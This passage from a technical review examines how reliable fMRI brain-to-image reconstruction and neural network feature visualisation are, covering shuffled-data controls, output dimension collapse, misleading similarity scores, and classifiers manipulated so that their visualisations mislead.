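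Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each photograph and presented the one most similar to it. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this after shuffling each voxel's values across the test photographs, which removed any information about what the person had seen. The selected pictures were still convincing. Shirakawa and colleagues gave only examples and did not measure a success rate, but the examples show that a good match can appear without any contribution from the brain. According to them, a later report instead presented three pictures chosen at random from five.

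Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend running shuffled data through the whole analysis, including any selection of results. By their formula, if a spurious method produces a convincing match once in 50 attempts, the best of 20 independent attempts will be convincing about a third of the time.

#### Output limited to familiar categories

Part of the explanation is that the NSD is less varied than its size suggests. The CLIP text features of its photographs form only about 40 clusters, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis, and many test photographs closely resemble training photographs. The translators in both systems are linear, so they can only return weighted sums of the feature vectors they were trained on:

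predicted features = Σᵢ mᵢyᵢ

Here yᵢ is the feature vector of training photograph i, and the brain activity determines only the weights mᵢ. If every training vector has a zero in the third position, every prediction does too, whatever the person is looking at. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. In their simulations, adding training examples solved the problem only when they came from new clusters, and the number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions.

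They also removed one cluster at a time from the real training data and tested whether the predicted features could still identify it. Accuracy was often 0%, far below a control trained on the same number of samples with no cluster excluded.

The systems also did badly on Deeprecon, a dataset whose test photographs come from categories absent from its training set. They turned simple geometric shapes into realistic pictures of something else. Deeprecon has only about 8,000 brain samples per person, compared with 30,000 in the NSD, which could explain some of the decline. But an older method, iCNN, which matches features of VGG19, produced faithful pictures from both datasets, so the Deeprecon recordings must have contained useful information that the newer systems failed to turn into accurate pictures.

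The generators also limited how closely the pictures could match the photographs. When Shirakawa and colleagues gave the generators the photographs' true features instead of features predicted from brain activity, the pictures had the right general content but still differed visibly from the originals. Better predictions could not have corrected these differences.

#### How much of the brain signal the methods use

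In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) made Brain-Diffuser compress about 14,000 voxel values into 50 numbers before predicting the image features. The reconstructed pictures still reached 95% of the score without compression for CLIP similarity, 89% for pixel correlation and 75% for DreamSim, a measure of perceptual similarity.

Such percentages need a baseline. If pictures made from random input already reached 80% of the full score, a result of 95% would represent only three quarters of the gain from the brain data. Mayo and colleagues recommend reporting a random baseline, a ceiling from the true image features, and a curve of score against bottleneck size. For the two image methods they tested, the baseline was high and the ceiling surprisingly low.

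A narrow bottleneck doesn't prove that a picture is spurious, because training optimised the 50 numbers to be as useful as possible, and 50 numbers can distinguish a great many images. But the result shows that a method can produce better pictures without using more of the brain signal.

#### Follow-up tests

In *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) accept Shirakawa and colleagues' diagnosis but offer a partial remedy. They removed every photograph containing a broad category, such as animals, from one person's training data and tested only on photographs containing it. They repeated this for 12 categories and four people. They used an object detector to measure recall, the share of relevant objects that reappeared in the reconstructions.

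| Decoder | Recall, category in training | Recall, category left out | Recall, left out but with synthetic fMRI | CLIP identification, category left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 0.330 | 0.073 | 0.273 | 82.5% |
| MindEye2 | 0.443 | 0.096 | 0.288 | 83.5% |
| Brain-IT | 0.495 | 0.312 | 0.386 | 91.9% |

MindEye2 lost most of the objects, even though its training included other people's responses to the missing category. Brain-IT kept 63% of its recall, so the severity of the problem depends on the decoder.

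To produce the synthetic fMRI, Kim and colleagues trained a model to predict brain responses from images, then applied it to photographs of the missing category. Adding these photographs and their predicted responses to the training data recovered much of the loss without more scanning. But the decoder had then trained on the category, so this is more a way of broadening its training than an example of generalising to something entirely new.

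### Scores that hide errors

The last column of Kim and colleagues' results shows that identification can remain well above 50% when the relevant objects have mostly disappeared. This test counts a reconstruction as correct if it is closer to its own photograph than to another test photograph. Shirakawa and colleagues calculate what happens if a method can distinguish categories but not photographs within a category. With k equally common categories and perfect recognition of each, the expected accuracy is

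0.5/k + (1 − 1/k)

Suppose the test is to pick the original from two photographs. A method that recovers only the category guesses when both photographs belong to the same category and is right otherwise, so it scores 75% with two categories and 98.75% with 40. Taking both photographs from the same category makes the test much harder to pass with category information alone.

The space used to measure similarity also matters. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe a result from *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (2025), their group's reanalysis of a study of mental images. Reconstructions optimised to match predicted CLIP features looked very different from the targets but scored about 75% in pairwise identification with CLIP, while pixel correlation was near chance. The CLIP score measured how well the optimisation worked rather than how closely the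 pictures resembled the targets.

A reconstruction score can also favour input that suits the decoder. *Beyond Grid-Locked Voxels* (2025) reports that predicted fMRI responses sometimes produced higher-scoring pictures than the measured responses did. This may be because predictions contain less noise. The scores therefore can't show which responses are closer to real brain activity.

*HalluGen* (2025) found that, for industrial photographs and brain scans, three standard measures gave higher scores to pictures with hallucinated content than to correct but slightly blurred ones. One was PSNR, which is based on squared pixel error. The hallucinated picture can score better because a false detail may affect only a few pixels, while a slight blur changes every edge.

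Human judgement isn't enough on its own, because judges can disagree. In *HalluGen*, two experts marked the hallucinated regions in 50 images and agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.30 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In *Lost in Visual Translation* (2026), 18 people judged reconstructions from electrical brain recordings, with a kappa of 0.110 for visual accuracy and 0.483 for whether the content matched. Asking people which object they see, as in the human classification tests of HOG pictures, is therefore likely to give more consistent answers than asking how faithful a picture looks.

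One can also test the predicted features before the generator adds anything, so that its realistic detail can't improve the scores. *From "What-If" to "What-Is"* (2026) does this for brain decoding. Its tests include whether the decoded features can be used to find the right image in a collection and whether similar images have similar decoded features.

### When visualisations of single units mislead

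Activation maximization has no target photograph, so its visualisations must be checked another way, such as against the unit's responses to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't trust your eyes* how far the two can differ. They added a circuit of six units to an image classifier, Inception-V1. One unit distinguishes photographs from synthetic visualisations, so the circuit can pass on the response of, say, a feather unit for photographs and a donut unit for visualisations. The resulting picture shows a donut, although the circuit's output responds to feathers in photographs. Manipulating the whole last layer in this way lowered top-1 accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

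Researchers added filters to a ResNet-50 that stay inactive on photographs but respond to the unusually high activations that visualisations produce. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and the classifier's accuracy didn't change.

These networks were deliberately manipulated, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested ordinary ones. If a visualisation explains how a "cat" unit responds to photographs, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They found that visualisations and photographs largely activated different units. They also proved that feature visualisation can be reliable only if one already knows a lot about the network.

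These experiments all used pictures made by gradient-based activation maximization and did not test evolutionary search or inversion. The inactive filters could probably also mislead an evolutionary search, because XDream often produced higher activations than any available photograph. It is less clear whether the six-unit circuit would mislead one, since its classifier was trained to recognise gradient-based visualisations and might classify images from a trained generator as photographs.

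Comparing earlier layers is also useful for inversion. A picture that matches a photograph in FC6 may have very different activations in CONV3. If so, the network computes nearly the same representation from two quite different sets of earlier features, as it does for metamers.

### Recoverable information and used information

Even a correct reconstruction shows only that the representation contains enough information to produce the picture, not that the network uses that information. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the rest of the network computes 3h₁. An inverse has its own weights, so it can recover whatever h₂ encodes about the image, even though changing h₂ never affects the network's output. The invertible RevNet of Jacobsen and colleagues is an extreme case, because its classifier does not use most of the numbers needed to restore the image.

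The difference has practical consequences for models that answer questions about images. To save memory, engineers delete some of the intermediate results that such a model stores for different parts of an image. *Pixel Decodability Is Not a Compression Signal* (2026) concludes that how well a decoder reconstructs a part of the image is not a suitable guide to what can be deleted. It tested whether the parts reconstructed best were also the ones the model needs most, using decoders trained to restore pixels from the stored results, with two random seeds per layer to measure how reliable the reconstruction scores were.

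To find out whether a network uses a property, one has to change that property in the representation and observe the output. The matrix with which Allakhverdov and colleagues swapped red and blue in an encoder's tokens could serve this purpose. To test whether a model connected to the encoder uses the colour information, a researcher could:

1. Apply the matrix to a photograph's tokens.
2. Give the original and edited tokens to the connected model.
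3. Ask the model about the colour of an object, or compare its class scores.
4. Repeat the test with random changes of the same size.

If the answer changes from red to blue after the colour edit but not after the random changes, the model uses the colour information in those tokens. A general fall in accuracy would be weaker evidence, because the edit might have created tokens unlike those of any real photograph. Comparing the edited tokens with those of a photograph whose colours really were swapped would help check for this.

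A test with no effect is harder to interpret. The model may have another copy of the information elsewhere, so that the output changes only when both copies do. Or it may use colour only for some decisions, such as telling a lemon from a lime, and not for identifying a car.
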